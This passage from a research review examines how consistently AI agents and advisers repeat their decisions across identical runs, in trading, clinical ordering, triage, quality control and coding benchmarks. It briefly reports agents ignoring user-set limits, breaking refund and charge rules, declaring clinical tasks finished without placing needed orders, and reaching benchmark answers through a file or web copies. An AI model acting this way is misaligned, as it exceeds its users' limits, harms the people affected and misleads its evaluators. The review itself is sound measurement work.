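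A single contest can still show what is possible, such as an agent losing half its money or ignoring a limit its user set. It can also reveal very large differences in skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a live contest for forecasting agents, calculates that 50 rounds are plenty to tell a decent forecaster from one that guesses at random. Telling apart forecasters that are all close to the market consensus would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions, or years of running the contest.

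Organisers could improve these contests by entering five or ten copies of each model at once. The copies would trade on the same days at the same prices, so the spread in their results would show how much a model's rank depended on chance differences between runs. They would still share one market, so a model that favoured technology stocks could win with all ten copies in a month when those stocks rose.

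Contests can reveal more about an agent's trading habits than about its ability to make a profit, because an agent makes many decisions for every final result. In Wang's backtests, adding an instruction to keep 30 percent in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky cut the share of money in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. An effect that large and consistent would be visible in a live contest within weeks, long before anyone could tell whether the agent picks stocks well.

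## Repeated runs of clinical agents and advisers

Medical orders are easier to judge than trades. When a trading agent picks a different asset on a rerun, it is often impossible to say which choice was better, but if a doctor tells an agent to refer a patient to a surgeon, a run that omits the referral is wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared medical orders of this kind across identical runs and found no earlier clinical study that had done so.

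### One thousand runs, order by order

The study used ten tasks from each of the five MedAgentBench families that may require an agent to write to a patient's record. In one family the agent records a measurement, and in another it requests a referral. In the other three, the right action depends on the patient's results. For example, the agent should order magnesium only if the latest magnesium level is recent and low.

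The two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, were small to begin with, and the researchers used versions compressed to four bits per weight. Each model attempted all 50 tasks five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. The researchers avoided temperature zero because their machine, serving one request at a time, then produced identical text in every check, which would have left nothing to measure. (When they sent other requests alongside, 4 of the 12 checks stopped repeating exactly, as the rounding experiments would predict.)

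| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present in some runs, missing in others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Orders sent to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different code, value or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
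| Average pairwise disagreement in orders | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Every row except the last counts tasks, and one task can appear in several rows. A missing order counts as a difference in the second row, but the rows for addresses and for codes, values and doses compare only runs that placed an order. The row for codes, values and doses also ignores timestamps and the labels attached to codes.

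Llama at temperature 0.7 was by far the least consistent. In the 43 tasks where it ordered anything, two runs of the same task produced different orders 78 percent of the time. In 28 tasks the clinical content itself changed. The code differed in 23 of them, a recorded value in 18, the medication in 5 and the dose in 3.

In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the higher number. Another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and a third entered 77 there. A doctor reading the second record would see a dangerously high diastolic pressure that the patient didn't have. In a magnesium task, one run requested a gram of the drug and another recorded an observation instead.

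Missing orders are harder to notice. In 26 tasks, Llama placed an order on some runs but not others. Of the 130 runs of those tasks, 72 contain no order. The agent declared that it had finished in 61 of the 72, while 7 ended with a malformed instruction and 4 ran out of turns. Some of these runs may have been right, since a patient's results sometimes call for no order. But the correct response is the same for all five runs of a task, so each of these 26 tasks must include at least one wrong run.

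### Orders sent to the wrong address

Some runs sent an order to the address that the record server reserves for that type of order, while others sent it to the server's general address. Some servers accept orders at either address, but in the researchers' test described earlier, MedAgentBench's server accepted an order at the specific address and returned an error when the identical order was sent to the general one.

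An agent taking the benchmark never receives that error. MedAgentBench doesn't pass orders on to the server, partly because restarting the server takes about 90 seconds. It checks only that the order is readable as data, then reports to the agent that the order succeeded. On a real system the agent would receive the error and might correct the address, so fewer than the 12 tasks in the table would probably end with a lost order. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks at least return the server's rejections, since a rejected order changes nothing and needs no reset. None of the 251 passing runs had used an address that the server would reject, so no run passed despite making this mistake.

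### Inconsistent failure

Llama passed only 18 percent of its runs at temperature 0.7, so most of this variation is among failures. In 38 cases across both models and temperatures, the orders for a task changed between runs but the verdict didn't. The agent failed every time in 36 of these cases. In the other two it passed every time, but the orders differed only in the label beside an identical procedure code.

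No task therefore passed on every run while its clinical content changed between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown inconsistent failure, and that they would need stronger models to show inconsistent success. A hospital would be unlikely to deploy an agent that fails four runs in five, even if it fails the same way each time.

The 50 tasks also fall into families of closely similar tasks, so they provide less variety than 50 unrelated tasks would. All of Qwen's variation in orders came from the referral family, where the number of tasks affected rose from 3 to 10 out of 10 at the higher temperature. Its orders never varied in the tasks that involve recording measurements. When the researchers resampled whole families instead of single tasks, the 95 percent interval for Llama at 0.05 ran from 0 to 100 percent. The study shows that such variation exists, but its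 rates are a poor guide to how often other agents vary.

Inconsistency rose with temperature partly because Llama placed orders in more tasks, 43 at a temperature of 0.7 compared with 21 at 0.05. Many of the additional inconsistent tasks were ones where it never ordered at 0.05. But inconsistency also rose among the 20 tasks where it ordered at both temperatures. The orders varied only at 0.7 in 10 of these tasks, and only at 0.05 in none.

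Compression seems to have affected how the agents failed more than whether their orders varied between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Qwen at temperature 0.7, compressed to eight bits per weight, and its orders still varied on the same ten tasks as before. The agent no longer sent orders for any of these tasks to different addresses on different runs, but the number of tasks with an order missing on some runs rose from four to all ten.

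Another limit is that the scaffold makes agents write their server requests themselves. A newer version of MedAgentBench supplies tools that do this for them, and GPT-4.1 reaches 91 percent success with it. Such tools would probably eliminate many of the malformed and misdirected orders, though not necessarily the wrong doses.

### Stronger agents on longer tasks

In *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on harder work. They adapted 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent searches the patient's record, decides what to do, places orders and writes a note. The server carries out the orders, and each run starts with a fresh copy of the server. Tasks have nearly seven checkpoints on average, and a run passes only if it meets all of them.

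Liu and colleagues ran each of 12 models three times. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 46.3 percent of its runs but solved only 28 of the 100 tasks every time. They give its pass@3 as 57.4 percent. With 100 tasks, the percentage solved at least once must be a whole number, so 57.4 can't be that percentage. The published figures are consistent if pass@3 was calculated by cubing each task's observed failure rate, which makes it too low. On that assumption, GPT-5.5 solved 28 tasks in all three runs, 21 in two, 13 in one and 38 in none.

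*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested agents on healthcare administration, with 25 tasks in each of three areas. The best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold. The table combines that agent's results with those from PhysicianBench. All the agents ran each task three times.

| Agent and type of task | Tasks | Passed every run | Passed some runs | Passed none |
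|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, physicians' tasks | 100 | 28 | 34 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, physicians' tasks | 100 | 18 | 29 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, requesting insurers' approval | 25 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing those requests | 25 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, managing patients' care | 25 | 1 | 11 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 34 tasks, a third of the total, which partly fills the gap that the small models left. A leading model could do these tasks but didn't do them reliably. Some of this inconsistency may come from the grading, since language models judge some of the checkpoints and one changed judgment can turn a pass into a fail.

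In the last two rows, the same agent got the same verdict on all three runs for 24 of the 25 tasks when it reviewed requests for an insurer, but for only 14 of 25 when it managed a patient's care. It failed all three runs on 13 of those 14. Care management includes a conversation with a simulated patient, whose replies probably vary between runs, so the agent may not be responsible for all of the difference.

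Neither benchmark compares orders across runs, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.5 ordered the same treatment each time on the 28 tasks it always passed. Larger models also omit orders. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed a checkpoint that required an action, they had usually written the correct action in the note but never placed the order.

### Advisers that nearly always repeat themselves

Models appear much more consistent when they only give advice. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas for *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or discharging the patient. They gave each dilemma to each of 12 models ten times at temperature 1.0 and calculated the entropy of each model's ten decisions. Entropy is 0.47 bits if one decision differs from the other nine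 and 1 bit if the decisions split evenly.

Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, meaning they made the same decision all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the dilemmas. In a separate test, three frontier models changed 3 percent of their decisions when asked the same question again, and less than 9 percent when the question was reworded without changing the values at stake.

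The researchers also checked whether the models were consistent only because the prompt forced them to choose. When they removed the instruction to choose, about 99 percent of the answers still recommended one of the options, and median entropy stayed at zero.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* reports similar results for 60 ethics cases, each with two possible answers. Over three runs, GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in 57 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54 and DeepSeek-R1 in 51. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave usable answers in 59 cases and never changed its answer in any of them.

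These results don't show that the advice was good. The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and a model that strongly favors one answer will give it every time.

### Asking for triage twice

Triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, usually has a right answer. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) is an early study, now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 as it was in September 2023. The model had to sort simulated disaster victims into four colours, from red (treat immediately) to black (not expected to survive). The researchers wrote nine prompts, combined each with 391 victims and ran every combination ten times.

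All ten answers matched in 49.3 percent of the combinations. In 2.8 percent, the model rated the same patient both red and black. Its accuracy was 63.9 percent, and it overstated urgency far more often than it understated it. Differences between repeats of the same prompt accounted for 14 percent of the total variation, and differences between prompts accounted for about 4 percent. Most of the rest came from differences between patients, which should affect the answers.

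The 49.3 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because one stray answer in ten runs is enough to break a match. If every combination had the same chance of a stray answer, a chance of about 7 percent per run would produce that figure (0.932¹⁰ ≈ 0.49), and two runs would disagree about 13 percent of the time. The actual disagreement rate is probably higher, since some patients are harder to classify than others.

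In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three current chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease, then repeated all the questions about ten days later (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Physicians compared each pair of answers and ignored differences in wording that wouldn't change what the patient did.

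| Chatbot | Pairs with a clinically meaningful difference | Unacceptable first answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 9 of 150 (6.0%) | 18 of 150 (12.0%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 of 150 (10.7%) | 28 of 150 (18.7%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 23 of 150 (15.3%) | 39 of 150 (26.0%) |

Each question has only two answers, so the middle column is already a pairwise disagreement rate. That rate may include more than run-to-run inconsistency, because Xiao and colleagues used the public websites and couldn't tell whether a company had changed its system between the two rounds.

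Every chatbot gave more unacceptable answers than inconsistent ones, so some of the bad advice must have been consistent. Even if all 9 of ChatGPT-5.5's inconsistent pairs began with an unacceptable answer, the other 9 unacceptable answers were followed by one that would have led the patient to do the same thing. Asking again would not have helped those patients. The errors were also most common where they mattered most. When a question described an emergency, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency 8 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 did so 22 percent of the time. (A later section covers ALLMTS, a triage system based on written guidelines.)

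### Why agents vary more than advisers

At temperature 0.7, Llama's orders differed between runs in 78 percent of pairs, while three frontier models changed only 3 percent of their decisions on the dilemmas. Temperature can't explain the gap, because the frontier models ran at a higher temperature, 1.0.

Model size is the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the 8-billion-parameter model that varied so much in its orders, gave the same answer every time in all 60 ethics cases. On the other hand, *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* found that a small model, Mistral-7B, was the least consistent on questions about HIV treatment that models answered with yes, no or uncertain. That study measured agreement by kappa:

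κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mistral-7B scored 0.32 on one computing platform. Two versions of Llama, both with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.62 and 0.96, so models of the same size can differ as much as a small model and a large one.

The form of the answer probably has a large effect on how often runs agree. When there are only two options, runs whose reasoning differs in many details can still end in the same choice, and even random answers would match half the time. Two orders match only if all their parts match. If the code, value, dose and address each matched independently in 95 percent of pairs, the whole order would match in only 81 percent (0.95⁴).

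Preliminary checks by Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest the same thing. When asked to copy one number out of a clinical note, one of the two small models produced a single distinct text across 20 sampled answers, and the other produced three. Open-ended questions about treatment and urgency produced between 14 and 20 distinct texts. Much of that variation was only in wording, but model size can't explain the difference between the two kinds of question, because both were put to the same models at the same settings.

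An adviser also receives the whole case at once, while an agent first has to find the facts in the record. Two runs that search differently may reach the decision with different information about the patient. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task and passed some runs but failed others on a third of the tasks, which suggests that even a strong model can be inconsistent on long tasks. PhysicianBench is also a stricter test than choosing between two options, because a run fails if the agent misses one detail.

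These studies differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes. A direct test would repeatedly give one frontier model the same patients, both as written cases with two options and as records it must search before writing an order.

### Variation within a model and between doctors

Chandak and colleagues also gave their 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians, whose decisions had a median entropy of 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The models' median was zero, so physicians seem far less consistent than models.

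But each physician answered each dilemma only once. Even if each of the 25 would have repeated their own answers the next day, giving every physician an individual entropy of zero, the pooled figure would still have been 0.855. The physicians' figure measures how much different people disagree, unlike the models' figure, which measures how often one model changes its decision.

Disagreement between physicians is better compared with disagreement between different models than with one model's variation across runs. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model and each physician gave to four values, including patient autonomy and the avoidance of harm. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, with no statistically significant difference. In the ethics cases, different models agreed with each other 79 percent of the time, while each model agreed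 with its own earlier answers at least 90 percent of the time.

A patient who doubts a doctor's advice can ask another doctor, who may well see the case differently, but asking the same model again will usually produce the same recommendation. The models were as consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians as on those where the physicians agreed. Four of the 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, also gave the patient's autonomy less weight than the physicians did (6 to 13 percent, compared with 44 percent). A hospital that relied on one of these models would apply the same low weight to autonomy when advising all its patients.

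*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison. In 2017, 137 physicians had rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on diet, with two imaginary patients. Avnat and colleagues gave the same survey to seven models. The table shows the median standard deviation of the ratings.

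| | Models | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, long visit | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| First patient, short visit | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| Second patient, long visit | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Second patient, short visit | 0.53 | 1.33 |

The physicians' spread again reflects differences between people. The models' spread is only an approximate measure of run-to-run inconsistency, because each model answered as 137 imaginary doctors with different ages, experience and types of practice. Those descriptions probably added some variation, so identical reruns might have varied even less.

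Less variation didn't always mean better priorities. Advice on diet, exercise and weight during short visits got a high rating from 38 percent of physicians, but in only 8.8 percent of the models' answers. The researchers consider this advice valuable and say doctors already neglect it. However, several models chose services that would add more years of life, on average, than those the physicians chose.

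### Doctors who judge the same case twice

Comparing a model's reruns with a doctor's requires showing the doctor the same case again, which few studies do. For *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) searched for research on random variation in doctors' decisions and found 14 qualifying studies. They classed only three as showing variation that depends on when a doctor makes the decision.

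In one of these, by Rutkow and colleagues, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 cases twice. In 12 of the cases, they reversed at least 20 percent of their opinions the second time. These cases were chosen to divide opinion, and surgeons agreed much more closely on a set of control cases.

Pieroh, Hohmann and colleagues (2022), in *A computed tomography based survey study*, measured how consistently surgeons agreed with themselves and with each other. Thirteen surgeons looked at scans of 60 patients with pelvic fractures and decided whether to operate. They repeated this twice more, at least two weeks apart, without access to their earlier answers. The published kappa was 0.54 for agreement with themselves and 0.42 for agreement with each other. Since the majority favoured surgery in about half of the cases, these values correspond to roughly 77 and 71 percent agreement.

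The figures depend on the pooling method. The 13 surgeons' individual kappas range from 0.49 to 0.95 and average about 0.69, well above the pooled 0.54. Agreement between surgeons within a single session, at 0.52 to 0.55, was also higher than the overall figure. Either way, surgeons agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other, but they still changed their minds on perhaps 15 to 23 percent of repeat readings.

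Current models are probably more consistent than doctors when the question is a simple choice. Models changed 3 percent of their decisions on the dilemmas, far below the surgeons' rates, and the triage chatbots' rate of 6 to 15 percent is at or below the lower end of the surgeons' range. But the cases were very different, and none of these studies gave the same cases twice to both doctors and models. They also include no human baseline for agents that write orders, because the surgeons only had to state an opinion.

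Some of the surgeons' inconsistency may have come from missing information. They disagreed most about a type of fracture whose recommended treatment depends on how well the patient can move, but they had only the scans.

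## Comparisons across models: are newer agents more consistent?

An operator with an erratic agent may hope that the next model will fix the problem. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times. (The researchers had dropped the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors.)

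They divide reliability into four dimensions: robustness, predictability, safety and consistency between identical runs. Robustness is whether an agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules.

### How the Princeton study scores consistency

The consistency score averages three parts, each between 0 and 1. The outcome part is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

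The trajectory measure compares pairs of runs on how often each type of action occurs and on how many edits it takes to turn one sequence of actions into the other. The resource measure is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time or number of calls divided by its mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the agent scores 0.61.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page that updates the results, explains that the outcome formula replaced an earlier version. The earlier version gave a zero to every task with both successes and failures, so a four-to-one split looked as bad as a three-to-two split. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test machine or from copies on the web, and blocked access to both.

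Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare disaster. Over the two years, accuracy climbed steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The latest update added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, and the conclusion did not change. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

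On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent across the 15 agents, but consistency ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84. Part of this difference arises because the least accurate agent already scores 0.72 on consistency, which leaves better agents less room to improve on consistency than on accuracy.

The settings may also have favoured older models. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero where they could, but left reasoning models at their providers' defaults. Four of the seven newest models are reasoning models, compared with two of the eight older ones. The effect is probably modest, since reasoning models were generally more reliable.

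### Agents that nearly always fail

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. But outcome consistency can also be high for a weak model that fails every time or a strong model that nearly always succeeds.

Rabanser and colleagues say that their normalization separates consistency from accuracy. The corrected formula does this only partly, because it divides by the same maximum variance at every level of accuracy. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average, so an agent with average accuracy a must score at least

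(2a − 1)²

This floor is 0 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.44 at 16.7 percent and 0.81 at 95 percent. An adjusted score can measure how far an agent gets from its floor towards 1:

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The table applies this to the tracker's published figures and averages the results within three groups.

| Accuracy | Agents | Outcome consistency | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
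| Below 30% | 3 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 44–71% | 8 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Above 74% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The published scores are lowest for agents of middling accuracy, as the objection predicts. After the adjustment this dip disappears, but the most accurate agents still score highest. The objection therefore explains the weakest agents' high published scores, but not all of the strongest agents' lead. The groups are small, however. The adjusted score is close to an intraclass correlation, so it also rises when tasks differ more in difficulty.

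Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability must be measured separately from capability unless a model is never wrong, in response to a related objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. At 80 percent accuracy, the outcome score can still be anything from 0.36 to 1.

A customer might notice the difference between these scores. When the agent with the highest outcome score (0.87) runs the same task twice, the two runs get different verdicts about 8 percent of the time. For the agent with the lowest score (0.55), this happens about 28 percent of the time.

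### Longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds at temperature 0.7, producing 23,392 completed runs.

In the simpler scaffold, average success fell from 76.3 percent on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 59.8 percent on those of 5 to 30 minutes. It was 50.5 percent on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours and 52.1 percent on longer ones. Some long runs may have failed because the program stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens.

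The main results give average success rather than pass^3, but they put bounds on it. If runs are independent, pass^3 lies between the cube of the average and the average itself. DeepSeek V3 succeeded in 92.9 percent of runs on the shortest tasks and 79.8 percent on the longest, so its pass^3 was roughly 80 to 93 percent on the shortest and 51 to 80 percent on the longest. Its pass^3 almost certainly fell as tasks got longer, but we can't tell from these averages by how much.

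The number of steps an agent takes seems to matter more than the time a person would take. Between the shortest and longest tasks, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while coding tasks of similar length need 15 to 25.

Khanal and colleagues also report that the variance in the four strongest models' results was 2.4 to 2.6 times as high on longer tasks as on shorter ones. They treat this increase as a sign of capability and advise operators to prefer models that show it. But they measure variance between tasks, not between runs, and most of that variance can be calculated from the average success rate, a, as a(1 − a). GLM-4.5 Air succeeded on 90.7 percent of the shorter tasks and 72.7 percent of the longer ones. Those two rates alone imply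 a ratio of 2.35, close to the reported 2.37.

### The newest models

The tracker doesn't yet cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, but other benchmarks have run them repeatedly. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks in industrial quality control. At certain points the agent has to check whether its data can support the next analysis and then, depending on the result, continue, switch to another analysis or stop.

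In one task, inspectors disagree too much about which circuit boards are faulty, even after the inspection rules have been rewritten. The agent should stop before analysing the reject counts, because those counts depend on the inspectors' judgements. On the first attempt, all 13 models correctly calculated how poor the agreement was, then analysed the counts anyway.

Each model attempted each task three times, and an attempt passed only if every decision was right. The table shows the published rates for six of the models, converted to numbers of tasks.

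| Model | Passed every time | Mixed, should continue (of 48) | Mixed, should divert (of 18) | Mixed, should stop (of 31) | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 63 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 67 |

GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 4 of the 97 tasks, but it failed 65 of them every time. Models were also unsteady in different places. GLM-5.3 varied mostly on tasks where it should have continued, and Kimi K3 on tasks where it should have stopped. (Peng and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash as opposites in this respect, but their figures show much the same pattern for both.)

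In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the job, and ran 32 tasks three times each with and without this instruction. With the instruction, correct decisions at points where the agent should stop or divert rose from 21 to 70 percent, while correct decisions to continue fell from 81 to 70 percent. Much of the agent's consistency without the instruction had come from making the same mistake every time, and the share of tasks on which the three attempts disagreed rose from 4 to 12 percent when the instruction was added.

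The ranking is different for coding. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran each of its tasks five times and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and on all five runs for 9, so it solved more tasks but less reliably. The standard deviation of a task's scores across runs averaged 7.3 points for Astra and 13.6 for Opus 5.5.

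Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model in that test, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Yet its total score varied by only 0.4 points from run to run, less than any other model's. Gains and losses cancelled out, as they had on SWE-bench. *ComponentBench* (2026) found the same effect in agents that operate web pages. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 percent of 278 tasks in both of its runs, although the result changed on about 48 tasks.

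Repeated totals are still useful for ranking models. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 14 models build 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests, and repeated the whole benchmark three times. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.694 out of 1 and Kimi K3 averaged 0.684, but Nukrai and colleagues do not rank one above the other because the gap is within run-to-run variation.

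Models can differ widely in consistency on the same tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the share with varying results ranged from 18 percent for a GPT Sol model to 46 percent for a Claude Sonnet model.

### Does inconsistency disappear or move?

These results may mean that inconsistency disappears as models become more capable and tasks become easy for them, or that it moves to longer and harder tasks. Two runs have different outcomes half the time when an agent's success rate is 50 percent, but only 9.5 percent of the time when it is 5 or 95 percent. As a model improves, it should therefore become more consistent on tasks it used to pass about half the time, and less consistent on tasks it used to always fail and now sometimes passes.

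The best evidence that inconsistency disappears comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that chain calls to online services. Every model solved 85 to 92 percent of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42 to 86 percent. For the frontier models, this share was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below average single-run success, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted all 25 facts correctly from technical datasheets in every repeat, while a weaker set-up got the same verdict each time on only 13.

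*ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on planning and optimisation problems and found that it repeated its successes less reliably on hard tasks. Of the tasks it solved at least once, it solved 7 of the 18 easy ones every time, but only 1 of the 11 hard ones. The share of all tasks with mixed results was similar, at 34 percent for easy tasks and 29 percent for hard ones, because the model solved fewer of the hard tasks every time and failed more of them every time.

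Larger inputs can have a similar effect. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), Claude Fable 5 sorted customer comments into themes. The difference between runs rose from 0.55 with 100 comments to 0.73 with 5,000, on a scale where 0 means that two runs found the same themes.

For a fixed set of tasks, the first reading seems right, at least for how often verdicts change. An operator who keeps giving better agents harder work should expect the second. Neither fully explains why Astra and Opus 5.5, both strong coding agents, differ in consistency by a factor of nearly two. A more direct test would run several generations of models repeatedly on the same tasks, from easy to very hard.

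### From a benchmark to one deployment

These comparisons are useful to the shop mainly for drawing up a shortlist and deciding what to test. They give it good reason not to assume that a newer or more accurate model will treat identical requests alike. They also point to likely faults, such as wrong charges or refunds, which were the most common kind of rule-breaking that Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench.

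The shop can't learn its own error rate from benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the most consistent models on quality-control tasks and the least consistent on coding tasks, so a ranking may not hold for refunds. The shop's scaffold, policy and customers also differ from those in any benchmark.

An agent that passed all 130 of the Princeton study's airline runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 23 in 1,000 requests, at the 95 percent confidence level and assuming the runs are independent.

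*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before testing starts and adding runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. It also keeps the measures separate. In a combined score, an agent's predictable running costs could offset its wrongly denied refunds.

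## Trials of voting and other remedies

An operator who can't make an agent repeat itself can run it several times on the same request and act on the most common result. Researchers call this self-consistency, and they first applied it to questions with one short answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, describe three steps:

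1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many answers at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Ignore the reasoning and keep the final answer that appears most often.

Voting relies on correct lines of reasoning reaching the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. In one example, about selling eggs, two different calculations give $18, while a third contains an error and gives a different figure. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, solved 74.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 56.5 percent with greedy decoding. When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the accuracy had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. This is weak evidence about how often two rounds of voting on the same question agree, because overall accuracy can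 stay steady while individual answers change, as happened on SWE-bench.

### A vote among five runs

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and takes the right one with probability p. If five independent runs vote, the majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The last column of the table gives the chance that a second vote, with five new runs, would choose a different action.

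| One run is right | Two runs disagree | The vote is right | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Voting favours the more likely action, whether it is right or wrong. It makes an agent that is right 90 percent of the time steadier and more accurate, but an agent that is right 40 percent of the time becomes steadier and more often wrong. When the two actions are almost equally likely, a vote over five runs doesn't help much. An agent that is right 60 percent of the time would need about 65 runs per vote to be right 95 percent of the time.

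If each of the shop's 1,000 daily requests has a 5 percent chance of a wrongful denial, a five-run vote cuts the expected number of denials from 50 to about 1. If the agent instead denies the same 50 requests on every run, the vote leaves all 50. (The runs also need different seeds. With deterministic inference and one shared seed, all five would be copies.)

Voting can make an agent more consistent without changing its average accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the effect. Suppose an agent is right with probability 0.9 on half of its requests and 0.4 on the other half. Voting leaves its average accuracy at 65 percent, because the gains on the first half cancel the losses on the second, but the average disagreement between runs falls from 0.33 to 0.23.

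*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on 198 hard science problems. Majority voting backfired on 56.6 percent of the problems for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Qwen's result is the better evidence because Llama's accuracy was close to chance even without voting. Using the level of agreement to decide how many votes to take made little difference to accuracy, which stayed within 0.2 points of the result from taking 64 votes on every problem.

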